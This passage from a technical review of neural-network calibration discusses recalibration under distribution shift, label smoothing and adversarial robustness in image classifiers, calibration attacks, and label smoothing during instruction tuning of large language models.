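In the larger study, recalibration removed most of the differences between losses. No loss consistently beat cross-entropy on the shifted images, and with nearly every recalibration method the differences were not statistically significant. The test compared dozens of combinations of loss and method at once, on networks from only eight tasks, so it could have missed a modest difference. The result extends Wang and colleagues' argument from familiar data to natural shifts, but it does not support their stronger claim that cross-entropy does better than the other losses.

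The choice of recalibration images mattered much more. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the familiar images used for fitting. The textures were unrelated to any of the tasks and numbered about a tenth of the familiar images. On all eight tasks, the methods with the lowest ECE and Brier score under shift used these extra images, whatever the training loss. Plain temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent of these methods.

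The combined loss is still a good option for someone who can't recalibrate. Under shift, the raw confidence of networks trained with it was not significantly different from that of networks recalibrated with textures. But recalibration can be applied to an existing network and undone without retraining.

#### Why textures raise the temperature

A texture has no correct class, so Roschewitz and colleagues labelled each one with the uniform distribution, 1/K for every class. They then fitted T as usual, by minimising cross-entropy over the familiar images and the textures together. For a texture with logits z_k and mean logit z̄, the loss is

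ℓ(T) = log Σ_k exp(z_k/T) − z̄/T

Writing s for 1/T, its derivative is

dℓ/ds = Σ_k p_k z_k − z̄

Softmax gives larger logits more weight, so the weighted average Σ_k p_k z_k exceeds the plain average z̄ unless all the logits are equal. The derivative is therefore positive, and the loss on a texture falls as T rises. Familiar images limit how far T can rise, because too high a temperature makes the network underconfident on them. Adding textures can only raise the fitted temperature, and the textures on which the network is most confident raise it most.

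In the earlier two-class example, the network has 90% accuracy and 95% confidence on clean images, which a temperature of 1.34 corrects. Suppose it is also 95% confident on textures, and the fitting set has 100 clean images and 10 textures. The best confidence for the whole set is (100 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5)/110, or 86%, which requires a temperature of 1.60 instead of 1.34.

| | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1.34 | Confidence at T = 1.60 |
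|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Corrupted | 70% | 82% | 78% |

Recalibrating with the textures reduces overconfidence on corrupted images by four points but creates almost four points of underconfidence on clean ones. Label smoothing produced much the same trade-off on text. The textures contain no information about the later shift. Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature, so any gain from the textures must come from a higher temperature.

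That would explain why the textures did not have to resemble the task. In a network's features, they are closer to animal photographs than to mammograms, yet they helped with both. It also suggests an easier control that the study lacks, which is to multiply the ordinary temperature by the same factor, say 1.2, on every task. If that worked equally well, the textures would just be a convenient way to choose the factor.

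The number of textures determines the trade-off between calibration on shifted images and calibration on familiar ones. The best number varied between tasks, but for most tasks and methods, no other amount gave better calibration on shifted images than about 10% did without worsening it on familiar ones.

#### A temperature for each input

Several researchers had already tried to make recalibration work under shift. Tomani and colleagues (2021), in *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, altered the validation images before fitting, for example by adding various amounts of noise. This improved calibration under shift, but *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) reports that it left networks worse calibrated on unshifted images than no recalibration.

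Kim and Kwon tried to avoid the trade by giving each input its own temperature. Their method uses the energy of the logits, F = −log Σ_k exp(z_k), which tends to be lower for familiar inputs and right answers:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature T₀ on familiar images.
2. Fit one bell curve, P₁, to the energies of correctly classified images, and another, P₂, to those of misclassified images and unrelated images such as textures.
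3. Give each input the temperature T₀ − θ₁·P₁(F) + θ₂·P₂(F), where θ₁ and θ₂ are fitted numbers.

The temperature is lower for inputs whose energy is typical of right answers and higher for those whose energy is typical of errors. The fit of θ₁ and θ₂ minimises squared error, with a target of zero for every class on the unrelated images. Probabilities sum to 1, so no prediction can reach that target, but the uniform prediction comes closest.

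The energy-based method did very well on artificial corruptions, but it had an advantage because it was the only method given unrelated images, such as textures. Roschewitz and colleagues tested it with and without those images and gave the same images to the other methods. Using the images made a significant difference, but the choice of recalibration method did not once they accounted for the images. Temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy-based method.

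Density-aware calibration, from *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023), adjusts the temperature according to how far an input lies from its nearest training examples at several layers of the network. It needs no unrelated images and can be added to other recalibration methods. On the natural shifts, it greatly improved calibration on mammograms, worsened it on tissue slides when combined with two of the methods, and changed it little on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. Distance in a network's features may be a poor guide when unfamiliar inputs look ordinary. Su and colleagues found that unseen subtypes scored as slightly less unusual than familiar ones on a related distance measure.

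### The price on familiar images

The trade-off in the two-class example also appeared on five of the eight tasks (Living17, Entity30, RETINA, CameLyon and CXR), where better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar images. The methods that used textures sometimes had a much higher ECE on familiar images than the ones that didn't.

The trade-off is worst for a network that is already underconfident, because a loss that lowers confidence further would worsen its calibration on familiar images. Hekler and colleagues (2025) report that recent published networks, including ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are systematically underconfident on familiar images, and that their calibration error falls as the shift increases. This underconfidence may come more from the training recipe than the architecture, since the small ConvNeXt that Su and colleagues trained from random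 weights was overconfident in all their tests.

Ordinary recalibration has the opposite danger for these networks. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes two networks trained on CheXpert X-rays and tested on MIMIC-CXR, the same pair of collections as in the CXR task. Both were underconfident on the CheXpert validation images, so the fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. The lowest temperature raises an answer's confidence from 80% to 87%. On MIMIC-CXR, ECE improved in some cases and worsened in others, while confidence on wrong answers rose systematically. The same could happen to a network trained with label smoothing and an entropy penalty if someone then recalibrates it only on familiar images.

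### Foundation models and ensembles

Fine-tuning a foundation model improved calibration more than any change of loss. The fine-tuned networks were much better calibrated than those trained from random weights, on both familiar and shifted images. Model size does not explain the improvement, since larger networks trained from random weights tended to be worse calibrated, and pretraining improved calibration even when the architecture stayed the same.

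The earlier findings mostly held. Before recalibration, the combined loss had the best calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, but it often worsened calibration on familiar images. Temperature scaling with textures had the best average of familiar and shifted calibration on six tasks. Su and colleagues also found that pretraining helps only partly. On their ImageNet task, it reduced the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes from 19.2 to 12.8 points.

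For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three randomly chosen networks. This improved calibration under shift with every recalibration method. But two details of the procedure mattered:

- Fitting a temperature for each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift. Fitting one afterwards gave better calibration on familiar images.
- Textures often made ensembles worse calibrated on both familiar and shifted images, though they had helped single networks.

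Both results make sense if averaging is itself a way of lowering confidence. Whenever the networks disagree on the answer, the average is less confident than they are individually. A temperature fitted after averaging removes any resulting underconfidence on familiar images, and with it the cushion that helps under shift. Textures add a second reduction, which can be too much. (Roschewitz and colleagues don't offer this explanation.)

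The loss still matters for ensembles without recalibration. Ensembles trained with the combined loss were better calibrated under shift than cross-entropy ensembles on all eight tasks, but worse calibrated on familiar images on five of them. For the best calibration overall, the study recommends fine-tuning several foundation models, scaling each with an ordinary temperature and averaging them, which does not require a modified loss.

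### What ECE and the Brier score miss

By ECE, cross-entropy recalibrated with textures and the unadjusted combined loss are about equally good under shift. They could still differ in selective classification, because label smoothing can damage how predictions rank by confidence, while temperature scaling barely changes it. Roschewitz and colleagues did not measure this ranking, so their results do not show whether smoothing damaged it.

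The Brier score is a partial check because it penalises confident errors. But it averages over every image, and the damage from smoothing is concentrated among the most confident answers. In Xia and colleagues' test on photographs and sketches, the extra errors among a smoothed ResNet-50's most confident tenth of answers came to 0.34% of all images. If each of those errors had moved from 60% to 95% confidence in a two-class task, and one correct answer per error had moved from 95% to 60%, the Brier score would have risen by only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 2, which differences between architectures could easily hide.

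A direct test would compare the five losses on each shifted test set by AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, and by the error rate among the most confident 10% or 50% of answers. Testing label smoothing and the entropy penalty separately would show which of them, if either, makes these measures worse.

Su and colleagues show that this measurement is practical and that it matters under natural shift. In their tests, AUROC was 15 to 18 points lower on unseen subtypes than on seen ones in three groups of datasets, and 5 points lower in a collection of wildlife photographs. They left training losses to future work, so it is still unknown whether label smoothing makes this drop larger. We could find out for the 420 networks from their saved predictions and labels, without new training.

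## Adversarial inputs

On text, label smoothing lowered confidence by a roughly uniform nine points, which can offset average damage of about that size. It offers much less protection against an attacker, who can search for the small change that most damages the smoothed network itself.

An attack can also make a model either overconfident or underconfident. Suppose one attack makes every answer wrong at 95% confidence. Accuracy is zero, so ECE equals mean confidence, and lowering confidence by 9 points reduces ECE only from 95 to 86 points. Suppose another attack leaves every answer right but lowers confidence in each to 60%. ECE is then 40 points, and lowering confidence by another 9 points raises it to 49.

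Most experiments with the three losses cover only the first kind of attack. They test label smoothing and measure accuracy under attack, but not confidence.

### Smoothing as a defence

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that label smoothing makes networks more accurate on attacked images without adding computation to training. On handwritten digits, they ran an attack that could change each pixel by up to 20% of its range. The attack cut a small convolutional network's accuracy to 11% without smoothing, but only to 82% with a smoothing strength of α = 0.005.

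That result looks too good for such light smoothing, since an α of 0.005 lowers the target for the correct class only from 100% to 99.5%. When the attack could change pixels by 40%, the smoothed network still had 81.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Stronger smoothing did much worse, with 16.5% accuracy at α = 0.4. According to a footnote, one of the other attacks would have broken the CIFAR-10 networks if it had run for more iterations.

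Their explanation concerns the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels. Let y be the correct class and j a wrong one, and suppose that small pixel changes affect the logits linearly. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most b, the answer switches to j once b exceeds

b* = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The denominator of b* sums how strongly each pixel affects the gap between the two logits. Goibert and Dohmatob argue that smoothing makes this sum smaller, so an attacker needs a larger change. But they print the formula with 1 in place of the numerator, which is the gap itself, and smoothing shrinks the gap too. If the gap is 10 and the denominator is 500, b* is 0.02. Halving all the logits gives 5/250, which is still 0.02. Temperature scaling therefore cannot protect an answer, and smoothing can do so only if it shrinks the gradients by a larger factor than the gap.

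In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) applied the full formula to handwritten digits, measuring both the logit gap and the gradients. Smoothing alone shrank the gradients, but the logit gap also collapsed, and the network became slightly less robust. Without added noise, accuracy under a 40-step attack was 0% at every α tested, from 0.2 to 0.95.

Smoothing helped much more when combined with random noise in the training images. Accuracy under attack was about 11% with noise alone and 79% with noise and smoothing (α = 0.5), though adversarial training reached 93%. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with noise and smoothing (α = 0.95) had 54% accuracy under one version of the attack and 41% under another, compared with 46% and 47% for adversarial training. An attacker would choose the more effective version against each network, so adversarial training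 still does better, with 46% accuracy to 41%.

### Stronger attacks

The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient in small steps, so it can miss a nearby change that would fool the network when the gradient points in the wrong direction. The network then seems more robust than it is. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested for this on CIFAR-10 with three stronger attacks, which vary the starting point, the target class or the step size. They also tried images altered to fool a different network trained with ordinary labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

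| Test | Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| Auto-PGD | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| Output Diversified Initialization | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD images made for another network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

The smoothed network looked far more robust than the adversarially trained one under PGD, but it classified almost no images correctly under the strongest attack. In the last row, images made without any knowledge of the smoothed network fooled it far more often than images that PGD had made for it. Harmful changes were therefore easy to find, and PGD had searched in the wrong direction.

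The apparent protection also required extreme smoothing. It became noticeable only when α passed 0.3 and peaked at 0.9, where the target for the correct class is 19%. A network that fits this target predicts with 19% confidence but is right on 95% of clean images, so it is underconfident by about 76 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that smoothing is still worth trying where a low level of protection is enough, but anyone who needs usable confidence would have to recalibrate such a network first.

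Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer an explanation for the failure of PGD. An attack has to lower the correct logit relative to the largest wrong one. Smoothing evens out the wrong logits, which leaves them with small gradients, so the gradient of the correct logit dominates the search and can lead it astray. They designed an attack that avoids this problem and tested it at α = 0.5:

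| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 51.15% | 44.54% |

The six points that smoothing seemed to add to adversarial training disappeared under the new attack. Published results may be inflated for the same reason. Three earlier defences that use smoothed labels lost 22 to 28 points of accuracy when Ma and colleagues replaced PGD with their attack. Under a combination of attacks, all three fell to about 36%, against 44% for plain adversarial training. These defences also differ from plain adversarial training in other ways, so smoothing may not account for the whole loss.

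Label smoothing can even reduce real robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes adversarial training with extra images labeled by another classifier. Smoothing lowered accuracy under attack, even though it should have made errors in those labels less harmful. The drop had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

None of these experiments included focal loss or the entropy penalty. Insofar as the two methods only shrink the logits, the formula for b* gives no reason to expect either to protect against adversarial inputs.

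### Easily attacked images are poorly calibrated

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) used an attack as a measuring tool. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They then sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups and measured calibration in each group on the unaltered images.

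On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy and confidence were lower for groups of images that were easier to attack, but accuracy fell further. The most robust groups had an ECE close to zero, and the easily attacked ones were generally the most overconfident. On ImageNet, though, the most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated. Predictions on easily attacked images also varied more between training runs.

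This makes sense because an image that a tiny change can push into another class lies close to the class boundary. A network should be unsure there, but large networks often aren't. The result does not mean that attacks cause the poor calibration, or that a network more resistant to attacks would be better calibrated.

#### Smoothing the vulnerable images more

Qin and colleagues used this pattern to vary label smoothing between images. Their method, adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS), works as follows:

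1. Sort the training images into ten equal groups by how easily an attack changes the answer, and do the same with the validation images.
2. Start with ordinary labels, so that the target t_r for the correct class is 1 in every group r.
3. After each epoch, measure mean confidence C_r and accuracy A_r on the validation images of group r, and update t_r ← t_r − s·(C_r − A_r), where s is a small step size.
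4. Keep t_r between 1/K and 1, and smooth the labels in group r with α_r = (1 − t_r)·K/(K − 1).

With s = 0.005, the target for a group that stays overconfident by 10 points falls by 0.05 points per epoch, or 10 points over 200 epochs. *AdaFocal* groups examples by confidence. Qin and colleagues avoided this because a network that has fitted its training images is almost 100% confident on all of them.

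The next table gives ECE in points. Uniform smoothing uses the α with the best calibration on clean validation data, which was 0.02 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.07 for CIFAR-100. "One group" means the adaptive method without the sorting step.

| Test set | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Uniform smoothing | One group | AR-AdaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.49 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.64 |
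| CIFAR-100 | 6.11 | 4.26 | 2.76 | 2.65 | 2.27 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 16.7 | not given | 10.1 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 18.2 | 14.0 | 16.3 | not given | 13.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 10.7 | not given | 8.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

AR-AdaLS had the lowest ECE in every row. The comparison with "one group" shows that the gain comes from treating images differently, not from tuning α automatically. On CIFAR-10-C, treating images differently lowered ECE from 9.6 to 6.4 points. A plausible reason is that corrupted images resemble the clean images that are easy to attack, and the network has learned to be less confident on those.

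The advantage over temperature scaling is much less certain. Temperature scaling has a reported result on only one corrupted set, CIFAR-100-C, where it beat uniform smoothing and trailed AR-AdaLS by only 0.8 points. That AR-AdaLS result came from the version that repeats the attacks during training, which takes more compute. The version that attacks an ordinary network once beforehand had an ECE of 14.2 points, slightly worse than temperature scaling.

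Even the version that needs less computation takes far more than ordinary label smoothing, because it requires training a network and then attacking every training image. In these experiments, the attack took up to 1,500 steps per image, while training used each CIFAR-10 image only 200 times.

The ensemble results support the idea that averaging networks also lowers confidence. Individual AR-AdaLS networks were already well calibrated on clean images, and averaging five of them made the predictions underconfident. Qin and colleagues then measured C_r and A_r on the averaged predictions during training, so that the smoothing took the averaging into account. This reduced ECE from 5.5 to 4.4 points on CIFAR-10-C and from 5.1 to 4.0 on ImageNet-C, though an ensemble of five ordinary networks already reached 4.2 on ImageNet-C.

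### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker may want to change a network's confidence without changing its answers. If a hospital's doctors review the scans on which a network has low confidence, lowering its confidence on right answers can give them many unnecessary reviews, and raising it on wrong answers can prevent them from seeing errors. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) studied both attacks, and a combination of the two, in *Calibration Attacks*.

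The combined attack raised the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 5.2 to 60.6 points, while accuracy stayed at 88%. A vision transformer fared no better, going from 6.4 to 61.6. In principle the damage could be worse still. If a network with K classes has accuracy A, an attacker can push right answers down to a confidence of almost 1/K and wrong ones up to 100%, which gives

ECE = A·(1 − 1/K) + (1 − A) = 1 − A/K

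For the ResNet-50, this is 99 points.

Most of the harm came from lowering confidence. An attack that only lowered confidence gave the ResNet-50 an ECE of 54.0 points. One that only raised it gave 12.4, because a network that is right 88% of the time can't be overconfident by much more than 12 points. The transformer was underconfident to begin with, so the attack that raised confidence improved its ECE from 6.4 to 4.3 points.

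Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. Starting from images with about 90% confidence, the attack on the ResNet-50 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by 10 points and 36.5 to raise it by a similar amount. Starting from 80%, it needed 6.5 queries to lower confidence and 9.8 to raise it. Much of this difference could come from the softmax. In a two-class task, going from 90% to 80% changes the logit gap by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4. Going from 80% to 70% changes it by 0.5, and from 80% to 90% by 0.8. But the attack on the transformer needed 20 queries to lower confidence from 90% and 884 to raise it, a difference too large for the softmax alone to explain.

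#### Does lower confidence make the damage worse?

Obadinma and colleagues compared many defences, but not focal loss, label smoothing or the entropy penalty. These losses could plausibly make the attack more harmful, because a less confident network starts nearer to the confidence at which its correct answers raise ECE the most.

Consider a two-class network with 90% accuracy. Its logit gap is 4 on right answers and 1 on wrong ones, and the attacker can change either gap by 3. Halving the logits also halves the attacker's effect on them, but it still leaves the network worse off:

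| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 98% → 73% | 73% → 98% | 34 points |
| Halved logits | 88% → 62% | 62% → 88% | 43 points |

Halving the logits helps on the wrong answers but hurts on the right ones, which are nine times as common. The difference shrinks as the attack gets stronger, because confidence in the right answers ends up close to 50% with or without halving.

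The published results for temperature scaling can be used to check indirectly whether lower confidence makes the combined attack worse. If it does, scaling should increase the damage to overconfident networks, whose confidence it lowers, and reduce the damage to underconfident ones. The table combines two sets of results from Obadinma and colleagues, one without scaling and one with it. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects.

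| Dataset and network | Confidence minus accuracy, before attack | ECE under attack, unscaled | ECE under attack, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | +3.5 | 60.6 | 64.3 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | +0.8 | 41.9 | 39.6 |
| GTSRB, transformer | −2.5 | 51.9 | 46.3 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | −3.0 | 39.7 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | −5.3 | 61.6 | 56.8 |
| Caltech-101, transformer | −13.6 | 41.5 | 31.3 |

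Scaling helped in all four cases where the network was underconfident, and it helped most where the underconfidence was greatest. It hurt only in the case where the network was clearly overconfident. The fitted temperatures are not given, and a few points could be noise, but the pattern is consistent with lower confidence making this attack worse.

The most successful defence overall, compression scaling, supports the same conclusion. Obadinma and colleagues designed it for these attacks. It raises low confidences on the assumption that an accurate network is usually right, whereas the three losses lower confidence. It limited the ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 21.8 points. Compression scaling would presumably do badly on heavily corrupted images, where low confidence is often justified.

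Two methods that change training, one of which adds a calibration penalty to the loss, left ECE under attack at about 60 points. Adversarial training reduced it to 43.1 points but also cut accuracy from 88% to 79%. Three adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard had an ECE of only 21 to 25 points under attack, but 14 to 19 points even on clean images.

None of these studies reports ECE on attacked inputs for a network trained with focal loss, uniform label smoothing or an entropy penalty. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* reports that smoothing reduces overconfident errors on attacked text, but lowering confidence by the same amount on every input would have the same effect.

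A direct test would attack each network separately, with some attacks meant to change its answers and others meant to change only its confidence. It would report ECE with and without a fitted temperature. It would also need several strong attacks, because PGD alone made a network trained with heavy label smoothing look more robust than an adversarially trained one.

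## Fine-tuned large language models

A large language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words and pieces of words. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains roughly 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, using cross-entropy on each response token. Any of the three losses can replace cross-entropy in this step, but their effect on the confidence a user sees is harder to predict because users rarely care about single tokens.

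### Tokens, options and whole answers

Researchers use the word "confidence" for several quantities:

- Token confidence is the probability of the next token.
- Option confidence applies to multiple-choice questions. It takes the probabilities of the listed options and rescales them to sum to 1.
- Answer confidence covers a whole response. Some researchers multiply the token probabilities or take their geometric mean. Others sample several responses and count how many mean the same thing.

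An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a confidence of 60% if the probabilities are multiplied and 95% if their geometric mean is used. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore warns against directly comparing studies that define confidence differently.

A temperature fitted to one kind of confidence can make another much less calibrated. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fitted a temperature to Llama3-8B's geometric-mean confidence on open-ended questions, then applied it to multiple-choice science questions. This raised ECE from 12.7 to 40.7 points.

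Some products define confidence in yet another way. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined language models fine-tuned to return probabilities over a list of options. One model assigned probabilities of 89.6%, 6.1% and 4.3% to three options and reported a "confidence" of 63.2%. That number is 1 − H(p)/log K, which measures how concentrated the prediction is and was never meant to match accuracy.

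### Where the smoothed probability goes

With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, label smoothing gives each wrong token a target of 0.00004%. Nearly all of the 10% that it spreads across the vocabulary goes to tokens that would make no sense in the sentence. If the correct answer is "A" and the model fits its target exactly, "A" gets 90% and "B", "C" and "D" get 0.00004% each, so confidence in "A" among the four options is still above 99.999%.

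The same holds for uncertain answers. If the n options together hold all the true probability, the ideal smoothed prediction, rescaled over the options, is

((1 − α)·η_k + α/V) / (1 − α + n·α/V) ≈ η_k

where V is the vocabulary size. Smoothing over a vocabulary therefore has almost no direct effect on ideal option confidence. BERT-type classifiers lost about nine points because their smoothed share went to the other answers. If smoothing lowers option confidence in a language model, it must do so indirectly, perhaps by slowing the growth of the logits.

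The entropy penalty's effect depends even more on the number of classes. At β = 0.1, it barely limits a two-class network's confidence. With 256,000 tokens, the same equation (a logit gap of 1/(β·p_c)) gives the correct token a probability of only 74%, if all the wrong tokens share the rest equally. A β copied from an image classifier is therefore a much stronger penalty for a language model.

Focal loss behaves differently because it gives no probability to tokens that are never correct. It flattens the probabilities of the plausible ones, so it can directly lower confidence in the answer options. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) reports a result consistent with this. They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and compared several stories from each model on the same prompt. With focal loss, the average overlap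 between stories fell from 23 to 16 on a 100-point scale and quality hardly changed, but they did not measure calibration.

A smoothing method could also favour sensible alternatives. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) shares probability among words with similar meanings, but evaluates how well the resulting model predicts text, not its calibration.

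### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Jerry Huang, Peng Lu and Qiuhao Zeng ran the main test of label smoothing in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They first used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to compare open models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning made the models visibly overconfident, whichever instruction data their developers had used.

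They then tuned three pretrained models themselves on three public instruction datasets, comparing cross-entropy with label smoothing at α = 0.1. They tested the models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Every test question came with five worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE in points, with the cross-entropy result before each arrow and the smoothing result after it.

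| Instruction data, model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU ECE | HellaSwag ECE | ARC-Easy ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Mistral-7B | 57.9 → 59.0 | 13.4 → 9.4 | 12.7 → 8.7 | 9.9 → 7.1 |
| Alpaca, Llama3-8B | 63.8 → 63.6 | 11.3 → 7.3 | 16.2 → 8.7 | 7.0 → 3.7 |
| Alpaca, Gemma2-2B | 52.8 → 53.2 | 34.3 → 12.5 | 12.7 → 8.7 | 13.1 → 6.9 |
| Tulu3, Mistral-7B | 60.0 → 60.3 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 4.4 → 2.1 | 7.8 → 3.0 |
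| Tulu3, Llama3-8B | 65.1 → 64.6 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 4.9 → 2.5 | 5.8 → 3.5 |
| Tulu3, Gemma2-2B | 53.3 → 53.1 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 4.1 | 8.6 → 2.9 |
| OpenHermes, Mistral-7B | 60.2 → 60.2 | 7.1 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.1 | 6.6 → 3.6 |
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 65.4 → 64.6 | 3.8 → 1.6 | 6.3 → 3.8 | 6.5 → 4.1 |
| OpenHermes, Gemma2-2B | 54.1 → 54.2 | 35.3 → 1.6 | 12.5 → 7.7 | 13.1 → 3.8 |

Label smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons and never changed accuracy by much more than a point. Two of the Alpaca rows have identical HellaSwag results, presumably because of a copying error. The paper also reports a root-mean-square calibration error that is often smaller than ECE. Under the usual definition, this is impossible when both use the same bins, so ECE is safer to rely on.

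These gains don't seem to come from lowering confidence by a fixed amount. If the Gemma model tuned on OpenHermes was overconfident before smoothing, its mean confidence fell by at least 34 points on MMLU, but by at most 20 on HellaSwag and 17 on ARC-Easy. Gemma is an outlier, though, with an ECE near 35 on MMLU whatever the instruction data, so something specific to that model may be involved. The comparison also doesn't measure how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and it has no temperature-scaled baseline, so ordinary tuning followed by a fitted temperature might have done as well.

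Label smoothing can take a lot of memory in language models, a problem it doesn't have in image classifiers, because it needs the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Huang, Lu and Zeng used a custom GPU routine to cut the memory for the loss and its gradients from 28 gigabytes in a standard implementation to 1.2 gigabytes for a batch of 8,192 tokens, which keeps smoothing practical as a baseline.

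### Small models with large vocabularies

Smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama3 clearly, the 3-billion one less and the 1-billion one least. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain this by the last layer. It turns a feature vector of length D, the hidden size, into V logits. If the features and weights stay within fixed bounds, the length of the logit vector can't exceed some R, which grows with √D. The most confident possible prediction then has one high logit and all the others equal, with a gap of about R between them:

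highest possible confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (V − 1)·e^(−R))

Suppose R is 15 at a hidden size of 2,048. The maximum token confidence is then 99% with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but 93% with 256,000. Doubling the hidden size raises R to 21.2 and the maximum for the larger vocabulary to 99.98%. On this account, a small model with a large vocabulary can't become very overconfident, so label smoothing has little to correct.

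The formula is correct, but it explains the test results poorly. It limits confidence in tokens, whereas MMLU measures confidence in answer options. Giving one of four options 99% probability takes a logit gap of only 5.7, which R = 15 easily allows. The bounds on features and weights can also differ between models, so a small model could compensate for its smaller hidden size with larger weights.

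Gemma2-2B is a counterexample. It has a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident model on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. The paper attributes this to soft-capping, a step in Gemma2 that shrinks large logits, but by the paper's own formula, smaller logits should reduce confidence. The trend across the three Llama models may be real, but its cause is still unclear.

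Their explanation for why tuning harms calibration is also theoretical. They cite a bound that links calibration on unfamiliar data to the variety of a model's features, and argue that tuning reduces this variety while label smoothing increases it. That is hard to reconcile with the tight clusters that label smoothing produces in image networks.

### Forty-two languages

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison across languages in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They tuned models on data in widely used languages and tested them on GlobalMMLU, which has the same set of about 14,000 questions in 42 languages. The table gives average ECE in points, with cross-entropy before each arrow and label smoothing after it.

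| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tulu3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5.1 | 31.7 → 4.4 | 18.5 → 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1 | 5.3 → 4.3 | 6.6 → 4.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.3 | 7.1 → 3.2 | 7.3 → 3.8 |

Standard fine-tuning worsened calibration in every case, and label smoothing reversed most of this effect without any fine-tuning data in the less common languages. For example, fine-tuning on data that contained no Yoruba raised the models' confidence on Yoruba questions but not their accuracy. Label smoothing visibly reduced the excess confidence.

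Smoothing also lowered ECE in all six comparisons on a second benchmark, MMLU-ProX, which has 29 languages and up to ten options per question. Those figures are harder to interpret. The paper gives an average entropy of 0.39 for the untuned Llama model. If this is the entropy over the answer options, mean confidence must have been at least 68%. Accuracy was 19%, so ECE should be 48 points or more, but the paper gives 14.3. Tuning also lowered Mistral's ECE on this benchmark, from 15.0 to about 13, which contradicts the general finding that tuning makes calibration worse.

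For these models, GlobalMMLU comes closest to testing label smoothing under distribution shift without obvious flaws. Like a corruption benchmark, it changes the input, in this case by translation, but not the correct answer. However, languages have no severity levels, and the models' pretraining data included many of these languages. There is also no in-distribution baseline, because even the English exam questions differ from the fine-tuning data.

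A rough comparison with the earlier English results suggests that smoothing did not make confidence more responsive to difficulty. The two studies used slightly different Llama models, both tuned on Tulu3. Accuracy averaged about 21 points lower across the languages than in English. If the models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence was about 19 points lower without smoothing and 18 points lower with it. RoBERTa's confidence also fell by about the same amount with either loss when the questions got harder.

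### Entropy penalties and conflicting results

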